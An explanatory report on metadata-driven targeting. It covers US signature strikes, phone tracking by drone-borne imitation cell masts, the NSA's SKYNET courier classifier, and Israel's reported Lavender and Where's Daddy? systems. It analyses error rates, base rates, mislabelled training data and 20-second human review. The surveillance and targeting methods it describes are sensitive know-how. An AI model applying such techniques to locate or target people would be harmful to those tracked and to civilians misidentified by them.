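# Signature strikes and metadata-based targeting in algorithmic warfare

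## What is a signature strike, and how does a phone come to stand for a person?

A signature strike is an attack on people whose identity the attacker does not know, chosen because their behaviour or traits match a pattern associated with fighters. A personality strike targets a particular, named person. Both terms come from the drone campaigns that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the US military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) ran in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan after 2001. In both kinds of strike, analysts rely heavily on mobile phone data to judge whether someone is a fighter, to follow that person, and to aim. Similar data later fed software that scores large populations, as in SKYNET, an experiment of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and, according to press accounts, the Israeli military's Lavender system in Gaza. Most of what the public knows about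 the American practice comes from leaked documents, unnamed officials and a few former insiders.

### The signatures

Drone strikes in Pakistan were fairly rare until 2008. Michael Hayden (2016), in *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare*, recalls that in early 2008, as director of the CIA, he began pressing President George W. Bush for more aggressive action against al-Qaeda in the tribal areas. Citing public sources, he reports nearly three dozen attacks in Bush's last seven months in office, almost three times the total of the previous four years. Some targeted known leaders, while others, Hayden writes, aimed to disrupt al-Qaeda locations and activities even when nobody knew who was present.

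The US government never published its list of signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects what officials, most of them anonymous, told reporters between 2008 and early 2013. Some of the signatures for Pakistan were plainly hostile acts, such as unknown men assembling a car bomb in a compound. Others included travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound and "consorting with known militants". The loosest were based on little more than sex, age and a weapon. One intelligence official spoke of large groups of armed men, and Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". For Yemen, officials described stricter rules, which required clear signs of an al-Qaeda leader or of a plot against Americans, such as a truck fitted out to attack the embassy in Sanaa. Experts still thought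 some strikes there had targeted local militants.

Hayden rejects the charge that such strikes were indiscriminate. He writes that the intelligence behind them "always had multiple threads and deep history". He cites a 2010 letter in which one of Osama bin Laden's lieutenants complained that 20 fighters had died in one place after gathering for a holiday against orders. The letter is good evidence about one strike because it comes from the other side's private correspondence, but it doesn't establish an error rate. In *Evaluating Michael Hayden's Defense of CIA Drone Strikes*, Zenko responds with classified reports obtained by NBC News. They identified one in four of the people killed by drones in Pakistan between September 2010 and October 2011, after Hayden had left the CIA, only as "other militants".

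Zenko also says that the CIA later renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes", and he said in 2016 that the government had never acknowledged signature strikes. But Mother Jones (2015) reported that the Obama administration had acknowledged disruption strikes in Yemen aimed at patterns of behaviour. Both accounts can be true if officials admitted the practice only under its new name.

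### Metadata and the Hayden remark

Metadata is data about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where, without its content. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014, Hayden, who had also led the NSA, and the law professor David Cole discussed its value to an intelligence service. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". Hayden agreed and added, "We kill people based on metadata."

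He immediately qualified the remark. In the longer quotation in ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), his next sentence is "But that's not what we do with this metadata." He apparently meant the records of Americans' phone calls, which the NSA kept in what he called a lockbox and could search only under strict limits. He added that nobody was using those records to map people's social networks or patterns of behaviour. Jeffery (2014), in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*, a student newspaper's report of the evening, gives slightly different wording ("We kill people with metadata") but the same qualification. The recording is still online, and NYC*BUG (2021), a computer users' group, places the passage at about 17 minutes 51 seconds.

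Hayden confirmed in general terms that metadata contributes to lethal strikes abroad. He did not claim that metadata alone is enough to order a strike, and he did not explain how it is used to choose targets.

### From a phone signal to a strike

That account comes mainly from a former JSOC drone operator who spoke anonymously to Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald for a February 2014 article in The Intercept. TRANSCEND Media Service reprinted the article as *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (2014). The "Drone Papers", classified slides that The Intercept published in October 2015, add detail.

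A mobile phone has two identifying numbers, one for the handset and one for the SIM card, the removable chip that ties the phone to a subscriber's account. The NSA can track either one, as Scahill explained on Democracy Now!. Any such identifier, including a phone number or an email address, is called a selector. A leaked slide in The Intercept shows a watchlist as drone crews saw it, with SIM and handset codes linked to named individuals.

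Analysts begin by assembling a file of what they know about a suspect's voice, friends, commander and subordinates, which they condense into a summary they call a "baseball card". For Yemen and Somalia, the file went to the president, who took 58 days on average to approve a target. Forces then had 60 days to strike.

The next step is to find the phone. Under a system code-named GILGAMESH, a drone carries a device that imitates a phone mast, and the target's phone connects to it without the owner noticing. Schneier on Security's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* explains that the drone can measure the signal's strength repeatedly as it circles, and that each measurement gives an estimate of distance. Together, the estimates narrow down the phone's position. The operator said the result was within 30 feet of the phone.

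Analysts then turn to video. According to a Pentagon study described in The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, they looked for distinguishing physical features. A British intelligence document on Afghanistan describes a similar check, which involves watching someone leave a building, seeing whether the phone signal moves the same way, and comparing clothing or gait. After the missile lands, the drone stays overhead to see whether the target is dead and the phone has gone silent; operators call a destroyed phone a "touchdown".

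The pursuit of Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, followed this order. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reproduces the request to kill him, dated 30 October 2012, which set four conditions: intercepted signals had to match the target, a drone's video camera had to lock on to him, someone had to recognise him by sight no more than a day before the attack, and the risk of collateral damage had to be low. Within a week, analysts picked up a signal from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. They matched it to a man in a robe and white cap, one of five men of military age there, and the drone fired. The task force logged one enemy killed but had not yet confirmed that he was Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that a joint Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib the previous day. Either the announcement described the drone strike wrongly or the man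 in the white cap was someone else.

The operator said every strike required at least two sources of intelligence. In Yemen, though, the phone lock could count as one and the drone's video as the other, so no informant had to identify the person. A White House spokesperson replied that assessments are never based on a single piece of information, but would not say whether strikes go ahead without human intelligence.

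### Three inferences

A phone is a proxy, something measurable that takes the place of the fact that matters. A strike that relies on one can depend on three separate inferences:

- the behaviour on record shows that the person is a fighter;
- the intended person is holding the phone;
- the phone is at the spot where the weapon is aimed.

Not every strike needs all three inferences. A crew that fires on armed men it has watched on video relies on a reading of their behaviour, not on phone data. When the target is a named commander, someone has already judged him a fighter, rightly or wrongly, and the strike depends on knowing who has the phone and where it is. An attack on the unknown user of a phone with a suspicious calling pattern needs all three. As an invented example, if each inference were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right in about 73%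 of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real errors probably are not independent, because a single borrowed phone can both distort the calling pattern and lead analysts to misidentify the user.

**Behaviour.** Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator, told Democracy Now! about his first strike, in Afghanistan in 2007. The crew had confirmation to fire on a group of men. The men's reaction made Bryant doubt that they were insurgents, because local people also carried weapons to protect themselves from the Taliban. We can't tell from his doubt who the men were, but a gun is a weak signature where many civilians own one. False information from human sources can also mislead the people who choose targets. In Kunar province, a business rival falsely denounced the timber trader Haji Matin as a militant, and US forces bombed his home, killing several of his family. Matin survived and became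 an insurgent leader.

The person carrying a phone may not be the target. According to the 2014 operator, some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their names. Others didn't know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. Taliban leaders who did know would collect the SIM cards at a meeting, "put them in a bag, mix them up", and hand them out at random. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," he said, in the hope that the right man was holding them. Analysts can also link a phone to the wrong person from the start. The source of the Drone Papers recalled analysts finding out, months or years later, that the phone they had been following belonged to the target's mother.

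In *Eyes Wide Shut*, Jenks and Corn object that signals intelligence has guided attacks for as long as armies have used radios, and that the article relied on junior airmen to judge a whole system. They add that if one Taliban leader swaps SIM cards with another, the strike still kills a Taliban leader. This is a fair answer to the example of the bag of SIM cards, as long as the cards stay among fighters. It does not resolve the problem of lent phones. Jenks and Corn accept that civilians may die in those cases and argue instead about who is to blame. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, shared the airmen's concern. He told The Intercept that other intelligence must confirm the person's presence, "because what you really intercepted was the phone".

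The operator insisted that phone tracking had removed terrorists and people behind roadside bombs in Afghanistan, but said it had also "absolutely" killed innocent people. He expected more mistakes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, where the United States had fewer informants. The Pentagon study supports his concern about limited data. Analysts received 8,900 cell data reports a month in Afghanistan, compared with 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. But scarce data can also prevent a strike. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in "The Drone Papers"*, notes numerous cases in Yemen and Somalia in which crews held fire because they could not identify the target or keep him in view.

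**Location.** In 2024, Human Rights Watch examined phone tracking in connection with Where's Daddy?, an Israeli tool that reportedly alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. The two most common methods estimate a phone's position from the masts it can reach or read it from the phone's own GPS. Human Rights Watch concluded that neither alone is accurate enough for a precision attack, and that power cuts and wrecked phone networks in Gaza made the mast method worse. It gives no error in metres, and its finding does not cover a drone that carries its own imitation mast. The operator's figure of 30 feet still leaves a circle of roughly 260 square metres, about the size of a tennis court. That may be enough to single out one person in open country, but in a compound with five men, whoever is reading the video has to choose among them. The video can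 also be misread. By Hayden's own account, a strike in late 2006 killed a one-legged man whom the CIA had mistaken for a leader of the Haqqani network, an ally of the Taliban, though he did belong to the network.

### Who were the other 136?

The best-known figures on this kind of targeting come from Operation Haymaker, a US special operations campaign in the north-eastern Afghan provinces of Kunar and Nuristan. According to a leaked table, 27 airstrikes over five months in 2012 killed 155 people whom the military recorded as "enemy killed in action". Nineteen were "jackpots", the people the missions were meant to kill. The military put its success rate at 70 per cent, which is the 19 jackpots divided by the 27 strikes and does not count anyone else who died.

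The Intercept's source said that every mission began as a search for one person, so these were not signature strikes. The figure of 136 others comes from subtracting the 19 jackpots from the 155 deaths. This assumes that the 155 include the jackpots, which the table leaves unclear. If they do not, 174 people died and 155 of them were not the target. Either way, close to nine in ten of those killed were not the target.

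Jurecic points out that people travelling in a commander's convoy are very likely fighters themselves, even if nobody knows their names, so the nine in ten should not all be assumed to be civilians. This argument is persuasive for a convoy but much less so for a village or a house, and the totals do not distinguish between them.

Counting the 136 as fighters is no safer. According to the source, the military recorded dead men of military age as enemies unless evidence emerged that they were not, so the label doesn't show that anyone knew they were fighters. The source did not claim that the dead were mostly civilians. He thought it more likely that they included groups of men or teenage boys who were hit because the target might be among them. To tell fighters from civilians, an investigator would need to know who each person was and what he had been doing there, but the Special Operations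 Command in Afghanistan declined to comment on the campaign. In the same five months, Haymaker's 27 ground raids killed two people and took 61 prisoners, who could be questioned about their identities.

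## How reliable was the NSA's attempt to pick out couriers from phone records?

Whereas Haymaker's missions began with a wanted man and searched for his phone, NSA analysts working on SKYNET searched phone records from across Pakistan for people whose habits resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a slide presentation dated 5 June 2012, describes their method and results. Edward Snowden leaked it, and The Intercept published it in May 2015. Couriers were obvious people to look for because the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking one, partly through calling patterns.

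Of the three inferences behind a strike on an unknown phone user, the experiment tested only the first, from behaviour to role.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The analysts searched about 55 million selectors (phone identifiers), covering every one that had been seen in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. They computed 80 features for each phone, covering its user's daily routine, contacts and travel. One feature counted the different mobile cells in which the phone had appeared, because couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The analysts did not trace calls outwards from known suspects, so a phone could score highly even if its owner had never called one.

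*SKYNET* (2015), a companion NSA presentation released by The Intercept, describes more fully what the agency found suspicious. The agency wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they called on arrival. It also looked for people who often swapped SIM cards or handsets, switched their phones off a lot, or only received calls.

The team had only seven examples of couriers' phones. For each one, they trained the software on the other six and on ordinary phones, then checked whether it could find the one they had left out. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

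Two rates describe how well such a detector works: the miss rate, which is the share of real targets it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets it flags. Lowering the score needed to flag a phone reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the team compared methods at a fixed miss rate of 50%, meaning that each method found half of the couriers.

The analysts' first method averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. To find half of the couriers, it had to flag 20% of the ordinary phones, or 43% when it used only the features labelled "outgoing". Random guessing would flag 50%. They noted that earlier trials had gone much better. Performance dropped when they compared the couriers with people who had also stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

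They then tried a random forest, a method built from decision trees. A decision tree classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it appeared in more than ten places that week. The software derives these questions from the training examples. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in those examples, so a random forest combines many trees, each built from a different random selection of examples and features. A phone's score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

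The random forest did far better than the average. When it missed half the couriers, it falsely flagged 180 of the 100,000 random phones, or 0.18%.

To find more training examples, the team then searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier", pulled out the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones out of 100,000.

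This improvement is hard to interpret. The analysts had chosen the extra phones partly because the phones' movements matched what they expected of couriers, so the software was trained on the analysts' idea of a courier as well as the behaviour of real ones. The slides don't show how many phones were added or whether the team also used them as test cases. If the team did, the test became easier, because it now included phones that people had already picked out for conspicuous travel.

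The results also rest on small counts. The test produced eight false alarms, but another draw of 100,000 phones could plausibly have produced four or fifteen. The sample of couriers is a bigger problem because it had only seven phones. Half of seven isn't a whole number, so the 50% figure for the first forest must fall between finding three and finding four. On ordinary statistical assumptions, a threshold that catches three or four out of seven might catch anything from about 10% to 90% of couriers in general. Even that range assumes that the seven were typical, but they were couriers the NSA had already identified, who may differ from those it hadn't.

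Another of the team's measures, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when they added the phones, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, so it depends mostly on how many couriers rank first or second. Presumably the typical courier moved up the list while the best-placed ones slipped. The closing slide lists the improved false alarm rate next to a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, close to the value before the change.

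### From error rates to wrong phones

A false alarm rate of 0.008% sounds close to perfect, but it does not tell an analyst how many of the flagged phones belong to couriers. That share is the precision:

precision = couriers found ÷ (couriers found + false alarms)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population searched. When real targets are very rare, even a small percentage of everyone else can outnumber them many times over.

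The slides contain no estimate of the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, each with one phone, they would account for one in every 55,000 phones searched. At a 50% miss rate, the software would find 500 of them and wrongly flag 0.18% of the other 55 million phones, or about 99,000. Only about one in 200 flagged phones would then belong to a courier. The table repeats the calculation for the better random forest and for 100 couriers.

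| Assumed number of couriers | False alarm rate | Couriers found | Phones wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | about 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | about 10% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | about 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | about 1% |

Articles such as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* made the figure of 99,000 well known in 2016, presenting it as a possible number of mislabelled people. The figure counts phones, and some people carry several SIM cards. It also comes from the weaker of the two forests. A fairer figure for judging the NSA is 4,400, which still means about nine wrong phones for every right one if there were 1,000 couriers.

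The team counted every flagged phone in its random sample of 100,000 as a false alarm, which may have made its result look slightly worse than it was. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the sample would contain about two of their phones, so perhaps one of the eight "false alarms" was a correct hit. This barely changes the totals. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000, and a test on 100,000 phones is too small to establish a rate that low.

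These totals would apply only if the NSA flagged every phone above the 50% threshold, and the slides contain no evidence that it did. An agency can limit its review to the highest-scoring phones, where precision may be much better, and the team did examine the top of its list.

### Phones the NSA was already watching

The analysts ran the forest on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top scorers were "tasked", meaning that the NSA had already marked them for surveillance. Six of the top 100 were tasked, as were 21 of the top 500. The counts expected by chance were 0.13 and 0.64. Before the team added the extra training phones, the top 100 had included one tasked phone and the top 500 had included five. The analysts took the 21 as a sign that they were "on the right track".

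The software's result was 46 times better than chance, so it had clearly learned something that distinguishes phones of interest to the NSA from ordinary ones. But the count measures agreement with earlier suspicion, and the NSA suspected people of many different things. If the chance figures refer to the same 55 million phones, they imply that roughly 70,000 were already under surveillance, far more than any plausible number of al-Qaeda couriers. The part of the list visible on the slide included people whom the NSA linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban and, according to The Intercept, members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". An intelligence officer who travels a lot and changes phones often may be worth watching, but flagging him as a courier is a false alarm.

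The comparison may not have been independent. The extra training phones came from the NSA's own reports, and some were probably already under surveillance. Unless the analysts removed those phones before counting, the software was partly finding phones it had been trained on. The slides do not show whether the analysts did this, and they do not identify the other 479 phones in the top 500, beyond a remark that many phones not yet under surveillance had "interesting travel patterns".

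### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts wrote that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. They put his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number on their slide and described him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the presentation contains no evidence that he belonged to one. The Intercept pointed out that the watch-list number seems to predate the experiment, so the accusation probably did not start with SKYNET. The software gave a high score to a man the government already suspected, and the analysts presented him as a finding.

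Zaidan's job as a journalist is enough to explain his score. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received some of his recorded messages, including a cassette that a man with a half-covered face handed him in 2002. Letters from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda treated Zaidan as an outsider. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to stay out of the details of a documentary Zaidan was planning. In another, bin Laden worried that someone might track Zaidan to a meeting without Zaidan knowing.

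A reporter who travels to meet militants can have much the same phone records as a courier who carries their messages. Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), "Our job as journalists is to reach out to everybody." More training data would not necessarily separate reporters from couriers, because they differ in why they travel and what they discuss, and metadata does not record either.

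In March 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on a list of people it was prepared to kill. The government argued that Zaidan could not rely on a leaked classified document. In June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let him use the document but dismissed his claims because he had not plausibly alleged an injury and so lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case. She accepted for the purposes of the ruling that his name was on a SKYNET list, but wrote that it was "mere speculation" to conclude from this that he was also on a kill list. She noted that he had not alleged that the United States had attacked or targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The law professor Chesney (2018) adds in *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American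 Citizens Under the AUMF* that the terrorist watch list was vastly larger than the list of approved targets.

Zaidan did not appeal. Kareem, who said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes, got further, but in January 2021 an appeals court ordered his case dismissed too. Henderson (2021), writing for the court in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, explained that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. Neither court decided whether SKYNET had classified Zaidan correctly, and the government never had to disclose what resulted from his score.

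### What a high score was for

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was the most prominent critic of the experiment. He examined the slides for Ars Technica in 2016. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his main objection, that there were "very few 'known terrorists'" to train and test the model with. Ball added that if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training, its assessment of the model was worthless. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

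Ball's point about reused records was conditional, and it does not apply to the couriers, because the team withheld each one from training before searching for it. It may apply to the ordinary phones, since Popular Science says the software was trained on all of them and then searched for the hidden courier among them. If that is right, the software had already learned that those 100,000 phones were harmless, and it would raise more false alarms on phones outside its training data. The slides are too brief to settle this, but Ball's complaint about the seven examples holds either way.

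Other commentators questioned the link to drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who asked whether and how SKYNET's output had influenced targeting. According to the article, it was much more likely that analysts used such tools as one source of intelligence among several. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

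The documents suggest that the courier models were meant to give analysts leads to review. The 2012 team called its findings preliminary and only hoped that the detector would perform well outside the test. In the companion presentation, the courier models are one item in a long list of travel and behaviour checks, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the resulting reports and decides which deserve priority. Low precision is tolerable for that purpose. A list of 500 phones, 50 of them used by couriers, would greatly help an analyst who started with 55 million, as long as nobody treated the users of the other 450 as couriers too.

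No public evidence links a SKYNET score to a particular strike, but this is less reassuring because the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the scores. The 4,400 false alarms are an estimate of how many phones the method would wrongly flag at one threshold, not how many people the United States attacked.

Human review can correct false alarms only if it brings in new information. The follow-up steps in the companion presentation mostly reuse the phone records. Analysts check who was in the same mobile cell at the same time, who travelled together, and which phones shared contacts or handsets. A journalist who meets militants could look just as suspicious after all of these checks. Information from outside the phone records, such as Zaidan's employer, might have cleared him. The analysts knew who employed him and listed it on the same slide as his supposed membership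 of al-Qaeda.

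## What do Gaza and later wars show about AI systems that nominate targets?

The SKYNET team was looking for leads, but in Gaza, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, the military bombed thousands of people largely because a similar program, Lavender, had given them high scores. The Israeli journalist Abraham (2024) published the officers' accounts anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. Lavender is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets but formally leaves the decision to a human.

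### How Lavender reportedly scored people

The officers said Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, lists photos, mobile phone information, communication patterns and social media connections among the training data. Human Rights Watch found further clues in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Sariel describes a similar "target machine" and suggests warning signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Changing phones or addresses is weak evidence of militancy in a war, because families flee from place to place and, as one officer told Abraham, people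 in Gaza change phones all the time.

Officers decided what score made someone a target. B., a senior officer, said that when officers ran short of targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because their superiors kept demanding more. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. When officers set the threshold low, the list included police and civil defence workers, who in B.'s view helped the Hamas government but did not endanger soldiers.

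Before the war, the Israeli military attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. There were a few dozen of these commanders, and analysts researched each one. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the military extended the policy to every member of Hamas's armed wing. This included tens of thousands of people, many of whom it had never tracked.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

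The denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation that Human Rights Watch found. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation is good evidence that the military had such software before the war. Public evidence of how officers used it after October 2023 comes mainly from the six witnesses, and Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

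### Learning from known members

Human Rights Watch infers from the presentation that the tool used positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier is trained on confirmed examples of both groups, in this case fighters and civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have confirmed examples of only one group, the "positives", and many people whose status they do not know. Most of these unlabelled people are civilians, but some are unidentified fighters. SKYNET's seven couriers and 100,000 random phones were a similar training set, except that the NSA team assumed all the random phones belonged to innocent people.

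One common method first trains the software to tell labelled people from everyone else, then corrects for the fighters hidden among the rest:

P(fighter | pattern) = P(labelled | pattern) ÷ c

Here c is the share of all fighters whom analysts have already labelled. If c is 10% and 5% of the people with a certain calling pattern carry the label, about 50% of the people with that pattern should be fighters, because each labelled fighter represents ten. The correction works only if the labels are right and the labelled fighters are typical of the rest. It is not publicly known whether Lavender's developers used it. Human Rights Watch considers the whole approach unsuitable for identifying lawful targets, partly because so much of the data is unconfirmed.

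Lavender's training labels may themselves have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained the system told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in its training examples. Software trained this way learns to treat a rescue worker's communication pattern as a sign of membership, and then gives high scores to other civilians who communicate in the same way. The mistake can go unnoticed if the people checking the results use the same loose definition, because they will count a civil defence worker as a correct match.

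### What the 10% error figure means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved the lists for general use. The remaining 10% is a share of the people flagged (a precision of 90%), so it cannot be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.18% false alarm rate, which was a share of all the people who were not targets.

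If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents, those 3,700 were roughly 0.16% of the 2.27 million or so who were not fighters.

| | SKYNET, first random forest | Lavender, from the officers' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 55 million phones | 2.3 million people |
| Real targets | 1,000 (assumed) | at least 33,300 (implied) |
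| Correctly flagged | 500 | 33,300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| False alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Precision | about 0.5% | 90% |

On these figures, the two programs were about equally likely to flag someone who was not a target. Lavender's precision is far higher because at least one Gaza resident in 69 was a fighter, while only one phone in 55,000 in Pakistan belonged to a courier. Lavender's false alarm rate assumes that it scored every resident. If it scored only half of them, the rate would be about 0.33%, but its precision would be the same.

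The 90% figure is uncertain. A sample of 300 people has a margin of error of three or four percentage points, but the changing threshold is a bigger problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose the list had 20,000 names when staff took the sample, and 10% were wrong. If officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom 30% were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%. It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the 90% in one place as members of Hamas and in another as members of its armed wing, which is a narrower group because Hamas also ran Gaza's government.

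### Twenty seconds

Once the army had approved the lists, the officers said, they no longer had to ask why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. For low-ranking suspects, they only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes the officer in English as admitting to having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each would take about 18 years of full-time work.

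Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated results even when other information contradicted them. It adds that the risk grows when people are under pressure to produce many targets quickly. Officers who know that a system is usually right and have dozens of names to review are likely to stop looking for exceptions.

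But the reported procedure would have failed even without automation bias, which leads reviewers to give too little weight to evidence that the machine is wrong. These officers did not have to look at such evidence. Confirming that a target was male could not reveal that he was a civilian, so even the most sceptical officer would have approved almost every man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

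B. defended the statistical approach, saying that a machine working "coldly" was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That worry about grieving soldiers' judgement in October 2023 is reasonable, but it is not a reason to deny an analyst time to read the file. Another officer said that junior suspects did not merit an analyst's time and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong people.

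The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. That may accurately describe the written rules, but the officers described what they did in practice.

### From a score to a house

The next tool in the process was Where's Daddy?, one of several programs that tracked thousands of people at once. It alerted an officer when a marked person came home, and the officer then proposed the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. One officer told Abraham about adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of strikes had fallen, without asking anyone senior.

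Mistakes could occur at each step. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, whom the military then bombed at home with his family. Another officer recalled a target who was home at eight in the evening but had moved his family to another house by the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. Two other families with children were inside.

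Lavender's 90% covers at most the judgement that someone is a fighter. If the inferences about who holds the phone and where it is were also right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would hold for 73% of the 37,000 people, which would mean about 27,000 sound attacks and 10,000 that went wrong in at least one way. The rates for the two phone inferences are invented, and the result depends on how the errors overlap. The share of sound attacks would be 90% if all three kinds of error always fell on the same people, and 70% if no one was affected by more than one. B.'s remark about borrowed phones suggests some overlap, because the staff who checked the sample may already have counted some of those cases in the 10%.

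Software also estimated how many other people would be in the house. It reduced the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had apparently left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents was assumed to hold five. An estimate like this can be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house, which might be empty or sheltering relatives from elsewhere. One officer said the military had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

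According to the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually. The officers also said that, to save time, the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. Without those checks, it had no routine way to find out whether the 90% figure still held.

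### Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iraq

Project Maven is an American military programme that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images. Palantir's related Maven Smart System combines these results with other intelligence to help officers choose targets. Computer vision can point out a vehicle, but it doesn't estimate whether the people inside belong to an armed group, so a person has to decide whether they are a threat.

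That division of labour mattered in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* for the software's role. Most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, known as Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that he and his two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press.

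The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the commander wrongly judged it to be a threat. That judgement is much the same as the one made in a signature strike.

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

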